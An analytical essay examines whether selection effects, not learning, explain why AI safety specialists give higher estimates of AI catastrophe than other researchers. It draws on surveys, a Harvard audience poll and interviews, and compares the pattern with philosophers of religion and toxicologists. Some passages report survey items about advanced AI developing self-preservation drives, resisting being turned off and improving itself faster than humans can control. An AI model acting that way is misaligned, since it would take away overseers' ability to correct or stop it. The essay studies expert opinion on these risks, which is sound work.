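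The 2021 medians were two or three times the 2020 median, even though both surveys had gone to people at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. A commenter on Bensinger's post was confused by the difference and suspected that something about the 2021 survey had either attracted people with high estimates or encouraged respondents to give higher ones than usual. Bensinger had raised a similar possibility, since some respondents had followed an online discussion in which he argued that the risk was high.

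The wording probably explains a good part of the gap, because a future can be wonderful and still be drastically worse than the best one possible. One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, would have given lower numbers if the questions had covered only terrible futures. But even a small non-response bias could have mattered. Of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of the five main research organisations, 11 answered the first question with more than 10%. If people with estimates that high were 1.4 times as likely to reply as their colleagues, only half of the safety and strategy researchers at those organisations held such a view.

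Bensinger, who worked in the field, had estimated that at least 80% of safety researchers at these organisations would give a very similar claim a probability above 10%. In the survey, 58% gave its claim a probability that high, so worry was less widespread among respondents than he had expected.

Two surveys nine months apart differed this much, so the rise from 10% in 2020 to 25% in 2026 is poor evidence that safety specialists have become more alarmed. They may have, but the people surveyed and the questions also changed.

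### The 20% figure reported in July 2026

In July 2026, the International Business Times article *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* reported that experts saw a 20% chance of AI doing something catastrophic within five years. The figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. The researchers questioned 272 experts in three rounds during late 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own.

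The experts rated 24 categories of AI risk and gave no single probability for AI as a whole. The highest average probability of catastrophe was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Burnham notes in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that this average fell to 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but it could also mean a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is very far from extinction. The newspaper also wrongly said in its headline that one in five of the scientists thought AI could develop dangerous capabilities, when the 21.5% is an average probability and not a share of people.

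Saeri and colleagues emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. These two channels led to 826 invitations and 163 completed surveys. The other participants, about 40% of the total, came through professional networks or a public form on which anyone could nominate themselves. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory, a safety organisation or a policy institute, or at least three research contributions on AI governance and risk.

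The survey also had a second filter, because the experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each one. A researcher who thinks talk of "dangerous capabilities" is confused would be unlikely to claim expertise in it, so the 21.5% may come mainly from people who take the subject seriously. Saeri and colleagues warn about both problems. Many participants are also among the paper's 188 co-authors. If they knew in advance that they could be, the survey would have appealed most to people who wanted their name on a study of AI risk.

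### How people reach the field

Many people come to AI safety through effective altruism or through someone they meet. In the talk *Will AI end everything?*, Grace says that on her first day in America, in 2008, a stranger who had agreed to look after her urged her to drop what she was doing and work on AI risk. She wasn't convinced but said she would think about it, and she later founded AI Impacts. So people don't always believe in the risk before they enter the field, although someone who had found the idea ridiculous would probably not have kept thinking about it.

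People also enter the field through fellowships and events for neighbouring professions. The Existential Risk Alliance calls its summer fellowship one of the largest programmes on existential risk. *Announcing the Existential InfoSec Forum* describes a meeting in Las Vegas in August 2023 for computer-security specialists, including newcomers to existential risk. EA Funds, a grantmaker, and CEA supported the meeting, so CEA helps to bring people into the field as well as inviting leaders to the summit.

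A guide from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, said that "many experts now think" current methods could plausibly produce AI that transforms society. A critic asked for evidence that the number was growing. The guide's writer replied that he had relied partly on surveys and partly on conversations with people in the field, and accepted that selection might have biased the conversations. This can create a loop in which the opinions of people already in the field help persuade others to join it.

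Few figures exist on what entrants believed before they encountered any of these programmes. The closest evidence is from Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, who found that 69% of their respondents had lowered their probability for the hostile-superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field, so people evidently do change their minds after entry. But respondents had to divide a fixed 100% among the scenarios, so a lower figure for one may only reflect a higher figure for another, and overall worry could have risen or fallen. Fellowship programmes could provide a before-and-after comparison by surveying all their applicants, including the unsuccessful ones.

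Funders and employers can filter the field further. A grantmaker who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe will tend to find proposals based on the same view more convincing, and an organisation founded to prevent such a catastrophe may prefer to hire people who believe the risk is real. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field, were among those invited to take both earlier surveys, so the samples included people who decide on grants as well as people who depend on them.

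Selection effects multiply across successive stages, so very worried people can end up overrepresented even if no single organisation is very biased. Suppose that one in ten suitable people is very worried about AI, odds of 1 to 9. If very worried people are five times as likely as others to seek work in safety, the odds among applicants become 5 to 9, or 36%. If they are then twice as likely to get a job or grant, the odds among those who get one become 10 to 9, or 53%. If a conference is then twice as likely to invite them, the odds among its guests become 20 to 9, or 69%.

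It is unclear how strongly funding filters opinion in practice. Attendees at the 2026 summit broadly agreed that a shortage of talented people, not of money, was holding the field back. If so, funders have less need to choose between good proposals, and a researcher with unusual views has a better chance of being funded. But people who had failed to get funding, and who might have disagreed, were unlikely to attend.

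### Whether selection explains the high estimates

The forecaster Nuño Sempere has argued that selection is a reason to distrust very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He put the danger at around 10% himself. His concern is with which arguments get made as much as with who joins the field. A small and able community has spent years developing the case that AI is dangerous, and nobody has put the same effort into the case against. As in Trammell's model, people who find the idea absurd drop out early instead of becoming full-time critics.

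Objections from newcomers and occasional critics stay rough, so they are easy to answer. Somebody in the community usually has a reply ready for each one, so each newcomer loses the argument, even if all their objections together would make a strong case. Suppose there are 20 good arguments on each side, and specialists have found 15 of theirs while occasional critics have found 5. A fair-minded reader will then see three times as many good arguments for the specialists' side, even though the question is evenly balanced.

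Sempere also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often come to see more risk from AI, and he suspected social pressure. He quoted a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking. After leaving, the co-founder said the workshops had partly been a way to make people afraid of AI and recruit them. A commenter who had attended two of the workshops thought neither had been dishonest. If Sempere is right about the Bay Area, some of the worry comes from what happens to people after they join, so selection on entry explains less of it.

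One reply is that the debate is now old enough for the imbalance in effort to matter less, because extra searching helps much more with finding the tenth argument than the thousandth. In the example, the difference would disappear once both sides had found nearly all of their 20 arguments, even if one side had far more people. This is a good reply if critics have had enough time and interest to find their best arguments, but Sempere argues that many left early. There is some sign of improvement in the discussion of Noosphere89's post, where Raemon wrote that he had since seen critics who engaged with most of the real points, though they hadn't changed his mind about the danger.

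Defenders of the high estimates also point out that social pressure outside the field pushes estimates down, because the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction there. A scientist or institution may give a low number to protect their reputation. Defenders add that if the risk were real, we would expect to see many arguments for it.

Some people may join AI safety because the arguments are sound, just as doctors may choose to study an infection because it is dangerous. A field formed this way would be highly selected and also right. But a field that attracted easily frightened people could give the same high estimates of risk. To tell the two apart, one would need to know how many capable people heard the arguments and rejected them, and surveys of safety specialists leave those people out. Stefan Schubert made the related point that people who think AI will be less important,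 for good or ill, take less part in the debate, which makes their views less visible. Their absence doesn't show that they had good objections or that there are many of them.

The spread of answers shows that some people work on AI safety without thinking catastrophe is likely. At least one respondent to the 2020 survey put the risk at 0.1%, and a quarter of those at the 2026 summit gave 14% or less. A person can reasonably spend a career working to reduce a 1% chance of human extinction, because so much would be lost, so selection into the field still leaves some disagreement about the odds.

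Selection on entry could account for the whole gap between safety specialists and other AI researchers without being extraordinarily strong. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% of conference authors gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. At the summit, at least 75% of respondents gave 10% or more to extinction or disempowerment. If researchers who see that much risk were five times as likely as their colleagues to end up at such an event, 38% would become 75% without anyone changing their mind. A ratio of 15 would produce 90%. Both ratios seem plausible, because a career in AI safety makes little sense to anyone who thinks the danger is tiny. The calculation treats the two surveys' different questions as equivalent, and it shows only that selection would be enough to explain the gap. Learning may also have played a part.

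A survey of people in national security offers a rough comparison with people who became concerned about AI by another route. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that over half of the respondents put the risk of a catastrophic loss of human control at or above the level they considered acceptable. Presumably few of them chose national security because they feared AI, but they may have chosen it because they take threats seriously, and those most interested in AI may have been the most likely to respond. According to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also supported the project. Its researchers were among those Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had approached in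 2020.

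## Familiarity with safety arguments and concern about risk

Safety specialists know the arguments about AI risk better than other researchers do, and they worry more. Learning the arguments may have raised their concern, or they may have learned the arguments because they were already concerned. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that went mostly to ordinary AI researchers, in which the least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Field concluded that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

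Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 answers, a response rate of about 10%. Most invitations went to authors from the NeurIPS conference, about 100 went to PhD students, and about 20 went to Field's LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, where Field carried out the study.

The survey included very few safety researchers. Field reports that 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on safety, but these percentages fit a total of 86 people, not 111. The safety researchers' average scores are all consistent with a group of seven.

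### Tools and agents

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field based on objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

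The clusters are tendencies that can overlap. About 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks the danger is real but smaller than is usually claimed could consistently agree with both.

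Field also asked how well respondents knew four concepts from AI safety.

| Concept | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals pursuing the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 21% | 63% |
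| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

The paper's abstract describes the 21% as everyone who had heard of instrumental convergence, but the figure includes only those who knew it at least fairly well. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialised terms from their own field. For example, 41% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning.

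People can also know an argument without knowing what specialists call it. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, which is much the same idea as instrumental convergence. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of respondents agreed with the idea while barely knowing the term. All four concepts come from the literature on why AI might be dangerous or how to make it safe, so the test measured how much of that literature people had read, not how well they knew the case against it.

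### How recruitment could produce the link

The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. Differences in familiarity therefore account for about 5% of the variation in answers. A handful of safety researchers could produce a correlation of this size even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among everyone else.

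When a sample mixes two groups and there is no link within either, the correlation in the whole sample is

*p*(1 − *p*) × (gap in familiarity) × (gap in opinion) ÷ (product of the two standard deviations),

where *p* is the smaller group's share of the sample. Seven people out of 86 give a *p* of about 0.08. On the five-point scale, the safety researchers' agreement that risks are overstated was about 1.7 points lower than everyone else's, and the standard deviation was 1.2. Field's paper doesn't give their average familiarity with instrumental convergence, but suppose it was halfway between "know a fair amount" and "know it well". They would then be about 2.4 points above everyone else, with a standard deviation of roughly 1.3. The formula gives a correlation of about −0.2, which is nearly all of the −0.23.

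Another of Field's comparisons has the same weakness. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The familiar group contained only 20 to 25 people. The seven safety researchers were probably among them, and their average score is too low for any of them to have agreed. Without them, the 15% would rise to a little over 20%. This is still below 41%, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

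Non-response bias could create a link between familiarity and concern among the other researchers too. Suppose Field had invited 200 researchers who knew the safety literature and 800 who didn't, and that half of each group was worried. Suppose also that 30% of the worried researchers who knew the literature replied, because the survey was about their own interests, and 8% of everyone else did. The familiar group would supply 30 worried respondents and 8 calm ones, and the unfamiliar group would supply 32 of each. The response rate would be 10%, as in the real survey, and 79% of familiar respondents would be worried, compared with 50% of unfamiliar ones. If familiar sceptics had been the most likely to reply, perhaps in order to object, non-response could instead have hidden a real link.

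Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond, and hopes that dividing respondents by occupation reduces the problem. Calculating the correlations separately for each occupation would help, but the main ones combine all respondents. Recalculating them without the safety researchers would be an easy check.

Larger surveys suggest the link is real, but they don't explain it. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues warn that thinking about a subject may improve people's predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are already concerned. According to the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), students who had taken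 a class in AI were more likely than others to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The class may have persuaded them, or students who already thought AI was very powerful may have been more likely to take it.

Third, something else may cause both familiarity and opinion. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) examined a similar puzzle with about 1,850 Americans. Of those who had heard at least something about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing. But the familiar group was also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease and private gun ownership, and knowing about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have caused that.

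In the experiment, about 350 of the participants read two short paragraphs on the benefits and risks of nanotechnology, and the others read only a definition. On average, the information made no difference. People with individualistic values became more favourable and people with communitarian values became less favourable, which Braman and colleagues took as evidence that values had led some people both to like the technology and to read about it. The experiment shows that a survey can find a clear link between knowledge and opinion even when giving people information doesn't move them in the expected direction. It doesn't show that deeper study has no effect, because two paragraphs are much less than a safety researcher reads.

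### What happens when people hear the arguments

Field's survey included a small experiment of this kind. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no clear difference between the passages. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Some respondents also gave reasons for rejecting what they had read. One was familiar with the argument but still sceptical, comparing a forecast based on rising computing power to Ray Kurzweil's and finding neither sound.

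A 2026 event at Harvard produced larger changes. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience at a talk by Soares, the president of MIRI, about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered matching polls before and after the event.

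Both polls asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Because people chose from seven ranges, the median could change only in large steps, so the mean better reflects how much opinion changed. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer.

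| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| All, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The people who knew least beforehand changed their estimates most, as one would expect if they were learning, since the others had presumably heard most of the arguments already. But those already familiar with the arguments had not arrived more worried than newcomers, which counts against the idea that familiarity generally raises concern. After the event, people who had known less gave higher estimates than those who had known more, the opposite of the pattern in Field's survey.

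Selection may explain why the usual link between familiarity and concern was missing at the start. A newcomer has little reason to attend an event about human extinction unless the idea already seems alarming, whereas a well-informed sceptic might attend out of professional interest. The newcomers in the audience would then be more worried than newcomers in general.

The choice to attend seems to have mattered more than the talk. Before the talk, 93% of the matched respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. In a 2023 poll of American voters that used the same wording, 70% agreed. If the gap between 70% and 93% came only from who chose to attend and respond, people who agreed must have been almost six times as likely to do both as people who disagreed. But some of the gap may come from changes in opinion since 2023,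 or from differences between American voters and the people on a Harvard bookshop's mailing list.

Learning may not explain all of the change during the event either. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree, although the polls were anonymous. Braman and colleagues also criticised designs that question the same people before and after they receive information, because people may change their answers to seem open-minded. They compared separate groups instead, but the Harvard event had no comparison group. Kestin and Soares asked about earlier familiarity only after the event, when people impressed by the talk might have felt they had known little before. Another 40 people answered only the first poll. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise would be about 4 points instead of 6.

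A single argument has much less effect on people who didn't choose to hear it. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, describes a poll that asked members of the American public to estimate the risk of extinction or disempowerment from AI, read an argument, and estimate the risk again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3%. In an earlier, much smaller round that also included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. AI Impacts calls this a casual poll, but the reversal suggests that whether learning raises concern may depend on which arguments people learn. The argument that experts take the risk seriously was among the least persuasive.

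Longer conversations may have more lasting effects. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes 97 interviews with AI researchers in early 2022, each 40 to 60 minutes long, in which Vael Gates presented and discussed arguments for AI risk. Researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more likely to accept the arguments. Five or six months later, 82 of the 86 people Gates contacted answered a follow-up, and 51% said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The question covered changes in either direction, so the 51% may include researchers who became more sceptical.

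The invitation to these interviews didn't mention AI safety, which should have made selection by opinion weaker than at the Harvard event. But Gates wrote in an online comment that the very low response rate had biased the sample towards friendly people. Friendly people may also be more willing to tell an interviewer that the conversation changed their minds.

The evidence so far suggests that hearing the arguments raises some people's concern, particularly if they are new to the subject and chose to hear them. It doesn't show that learning explains most of the gap in concern between specialists and other researchers. A better test would randomly assign researchers to a long course covering both sides or to a comparison group, then follow up months later. For people already in a profession, the nearest substitute is to ask what they believed before they entered it.

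### Interviews about automating AI research

People can also learn things from daily work in a field that they can't learn from reading. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could do AI research. Such systems might design better successors, which would design still better ones, until progress no longer depended on people. An intelligence explosion is a version of this process in which capabilities grow faster and faster.

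Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than humans could understand or control it.

The researchers had invited 182 people, so about one in seven took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops on related subjects. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and through contacts from MATS, a training programme in alignment research. Field and colleagues looked for disagreement and asked participants to suggest people who might hold different views. This was a sensible way to collect a range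 of arguments, but the figure of 20 out of 25 is a poor guide to opinion in the profession, because people who have never taken the idea seriously seldom write papers about it, even to criticise it.

The interview itself may have raised the number further. Participants discussed how AI might automate research, and how organisations would respond, before the interviewer asked how this risk compared with others. Discussing one danger for half an hour could make it seem more urgent, which would be a framing effect. Asking an open question like UCL's at the start would have shown how many people thought of the risk unprompted.

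Seven of the participants worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would need a conceptual breakthrough. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, but one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

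The two groups also described very different workplaces. All the company researchers said colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and some said their leaders encouraged this. A PhD student thought most AI researchers never considered the problem. Another academic said people who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), an article on the same interviews, lists three explanations that participants gave for the divide. The first is selection on entry, because people who believe in the technology are more likely to leave academia for the companies, which also offer very high salaries and large research budgets. The second is closeness to progress. One participant described hearing objections inside a company and then seeing them proved wrong as the technology advanced, which would be a learning effect.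 The third is hype, because companies have a reason to exaggerate when they need to impress investors.

The interviews can't show how much each explanation contributes, because the researchers spoke to each person only once, after that person had chosen an employer. Social pressure may also have affected answers on both sides. Academics who fear ridicule for discussing an intelligence explosion may take it more seriously than they admit, and sceptics at a company whose leaders often discuss it may keep quiet. Anonymity should have reduced this pressure, but participants knew the interviewer would hear their answers.

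How the researchers recruited participants could also explain part of the divide. If more of the company staff came through MATS contacts and more of the academics through published papers, the company group would over-represent people with friends in AI safety. Readers can't check this because the table of participants doesn't show how each person was recruited. Larger samples show little sign of a general divide between industry and academia. The two groups gave the same median extinction risk in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and Gates found no big difference in how the two groups received the arguments. But those samples covered industry as a whole, so frontier companies could still be unusual.

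Field adds that AI systems have reached some of the milestones participants named, and that one system has produced papers that passed peer review for a conference workshop. This progress supports the company researchers' view of how fast AI would improve and makes it less likely that their expectations were only hype. But as with the AGI researchers' early forecasts, being right about the pace doesn't show whether the company researchers already expected rapid progress when they joined.

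Researchers who have left the companies could help distinguish between the explanations. They have seen progress from the inside but no longer depend on the salary or the approval of colleagues, so if closeness to progress explains the divide, their views should still resemble those of current staff. The four in this study had mixed views about how clear the path was, but four people are too few to settle the question, and sceptics may have been more likely to leave.

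## Philosophers of religion and scientists who judge risk

Philosophy of religion allows a clearer test of selection than AI does, because its specialists differ greatly from other philosophers and one researcher has asked them how their beliefs changed. In 2009, 931 philosophers answered the PhilPapers survey. Of the 47 who specialised in philosophy of religion, 72% accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 12% of the others. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz 2018) lists two later surveys with a similar gap (73% against 24%, and 61% against 15%). When 1,785 philosophers took a new version of the PhilPapers survey in 2020, 78% of the specialists who chose a side favoured theism, compared with 17% of the others. Specialists and non-specialists disagreed far more about religion than about any other subject.

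In *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8*, Pearce quotes the writer Adriano Mannino's two possible explanations for why philosophers of religion believe in God more often than other philosophers do. Specialists may know the arguments better and find those for God stronger, or religious people may be more likely to become philosophers of religion. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that the relevant experts on God, if there are any, are philosophers of religion rather than philosophers in general. But their agreement is much weaker evidence if most of them already believed in God when they chose the subject.

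### Asking specialists how their beliefs changed

De Cruz recruited philosophers of religion through a mailing list and two philosophy blogs. She analysed the answers of the 139 who finished or nearly finished her questionnaire, all of whom had a doctorate or were graduate students. They described in their own words why they had specialised, what they believed now, and whether their religious beliefs had changed, "especially in the time since you were a philosopher". Two graduate students sorted the answers into categories.

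Of the 139, 85 were theists (80 of them Christians), 25 were atheists and 8 were agnostics. The rest held less common views or gave no clear answer. Seventeen had lost their religious belief, often as undergraduates, and 13 had become believers. Many others reported smaller changes, such as becoming less dogmatic or finding better arguments for what they already believed.

De Cruz didn't ask separately about belief before entry, but we can roughly estimate it from her counts for the 118 people who are now theists, atheists or agnostics, if we assume that anyone who reported no conversion began on their current side.

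| | Theist now | Atheist or agnostic now | Total at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began as a believer | 74 | 12 | 86 |
| Began as a non-believer | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| Total now | 85 | 33 | 118 |

Eleven non-theists became theists and 12 theists stopped being theists, so the share of theists hardly changed, from 73% to 72%. If the group had started with the same share of theists as other philosophers in 2009, 12%, only about 14 of the 118 would have been theists, and at least 71 others would have had to convert to produce today's 85. What people learned in the specialism therefore explains almost none of the gap between them and other philosophers.

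Comparing groups at one time gives only the bottom row of this table, and very different histories could produce the same row. De Cruz's question fills in the rows above it, so her design separates selection from learning better than the PhilPapers comparison does.

The reasons people gave for specialising also suggest selection on entry. About 44% mentioned a religious upbringing, identity or experience, and 33% mentioned an interest in the philosophical questions. Only 10 people, all Christians, said they wanted to defend or spread their faith, but 20 gave their religion priority over their philosophy. One assistant professor said he would "redo my sums" if philosophy contradicted the plain reading of Scripture.

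### Which way the arguments pushed

Mannino used an earlier count of the answers to De Cruz's survey, in which 12% had moved towards atheism or agnosticism and 8% towards theism. He took this as evidence that expert knowledge doesn't favour theism. Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, objected that the analysis has to allow for most respondents being theists. This makes a large difference. In the table above, non-believers were more than twice as likely as believers to change sides, since 11 of 32 non-believers gained a faith (34%) and 12 of 86 believers lost theirs (14%).

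Selection on exit could have produced that difference, however, because De Cruz surveyed only people who were still in the field. Someone who loses their faith may also lose interest in philosophy of religion, and an atheist who finds the arguments for God weak may move to another subject. Suppose half of the people in each of these groups left. Then 24 of 98 believers would have lost their faith (24%) and 11 of 53 non-believers would have gained one (21%), so the apparent advantage for theism would disappear.

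The survey also had no comparison group. Other philosophers may have been more religious before they trained, in which case part of the gap comes from their becoming less religious and not from who chose philosophy of religion. There is no response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. Memory is less of a problem than usual, because few people forget whether they once believed in God, but they may be much worse at remembering why they changed. De Cruz warns that people can't identify everything that influenced them, and that philosophers like to see themselves as guided by argument.

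De Cruz thinks self-selection can create a false sense of consensus among philosophers of religion, but she doesn't think it alone should make them doubt their views, because a Christian upbringing doesn't make anyone worse at philosophy. She worries more that specialists' shared background has kept them from examining most of the world's religious ideas. She compares them to someone who argues carefully for one of three answers to a puzzle, then discovers that pages are missing from the book and there were 30 answers. Sempere makes a similar complaint about AI risk, that a community of believers has developed one side of the case much further than the other.

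### Nuclear waste and scientific discipline

Disputes about technological risk are closer to the dispute about AI, because the experts are scientists and some work for the industries concerned. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) reports a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, particularly nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did.

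Learning could explain this, since biologists study what radiation does to living things and engineers study how to contain it. But life scientists also saw more environmental risk in general, and they strongly opposed imposing risks on people who hadn't consented. Knowing about radiation damage doesn't lead to a moral view about consent. People with different values may have chosen different sciences, or absorbed those values from their colleagues.

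Scientists' views of nuclear risk also varied with their employer, even after Barke and Jenkins-Smith controlled for field of research. Those at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories.

### Toxicologists and their employers

Surveys of toxicologists, who study the harmful effects of chemicals, come closer to isolating the employer's effect because everyone belongs to the same profession. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, describes a survey of 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, reports a survey sent to all 490 members of the Canadian society in 1993, and 150 replied (31%). *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996), by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, reports a survey sent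 to all 857 members of the British society, and 312 replied (36%).

All three surveys asked whether we can be reasonably sure that a chemical causes cancer in humans if there is evidence that it causes cancer in animals. The table shows the share who agreed.

| Country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |

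In every country, toxicologists in industry were the least likely to agree. Given the group sizes, either the Canadian or the British gap alone could be due to chance, but three gaps in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance.

Industry toxicologists generally trusted animal tests about as much as academics did, or more. In Canada, about 68% of them agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, compared with 72% of academics. In Britain, 52% of them agreed, compared with 37% of academics. Their confidence fell when they were told that the test had found cancer, as one would expect if their employers' interests affected their judgement.

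There is also a respectable scientific reason to trust animal tests in general but doubt the ones that find cancer. Those tests often use very high doses, and 86% of all the British toxicologists agreed that they overestimate human risk because some cancers appear only at such doses. People in industry did more product testing, so they may have seen this problem more often, and the gap may partly reflect what they learned from that work.

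Slovic and colleagues point out that the groups also differed in other ways. In Britain, women made up 38% of the academics but 23% of those in industry, and women were more likely to accept that animal cancers predict human ones. Gender can't explain much of the gap, though. The share of women differed by only 15 percentage points, so gender could produce the whole ten-point gap between academics and industry only if women were over 60 points more likely than men to agree. Differences in experience are harder to rule out. Academics had spent more time on research and less on assessing risks, and Slovic and colleagues concluded that the causes couldn't be separated without a study designed for the purpose.

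Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998), in *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, found that 19 senior managers at a large British chemical company saw even less risk in chemicals than the British toxicologists did. Senior managers at a chemical company may always have been comfortable with chemicals, or may have become so as they were promoted. It is hard to conclude more from 19 people at one firm.

### Whether political outlook explains the gaps

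Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, proposed that some elite groups' worries about new technology were partly a substitute for deeper criticism of American society. If so, a person's politics might affect both their choice of profession and their view of its risks. Lynn (1986) similarly suspected that occupational health experts' political and social values affected which scientific assumptions they preferred, and that these values were linked to where they worked. To find out, she interviewed 136 physicians and industrial hygienists in industry, universities and government.

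Slovic and colleagues averaged each Canadian toxicologist's ratings of 38 hazards, from nuclear power to street drugs. Those with higher averages were more likely to think that people in authority abuse their power (a correlation of 0.25) and that a more equal society would have fewer problems (0.20). Political outlook was therefore linked to risk perception, but each attitude accounted for only 4% to 6% of the variation in average ratings.

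The link was also inconsistent. When the toxicologists judged the results of four animal studies of an unnamed chemical, those who saw stronger evidence of cancer were *less* likely to think that people in authority abuse their power. If general distrust of authority drove judgements of chemical risk, both links should have run in the same direction.

The ratings suggest that people bring a general attitude to risk into their profession. Toxicologists who rated one hazard as high-risk tended to rate others that way too, and the correlation between ratings for nuclear power and street drugs was 0.32. Training in toxicology is unlikely to explain that correlation, though some people may simply choose high numbers on any scale. The review *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* concludes that worldviews and values influence scientists particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise.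 Whether AI will cause human extinction is a question far beyond those limits.

Discipline, employer and political outlook were all linked to these experts' judgements. But none of the surveys asked what people believed before they took their jobs, so the direction of influence is unknown.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

In an online debate about why AI researchers aren't more alarmed, a commenter objected to the use of Bensinger's 2021 survey of people who worked on long-term AI risk. The commenter compared this to citing philosophers of religion as evidence that most philosophers are theists, and suspected that the AI Impacts surveys had the same problem to a lesser degree.

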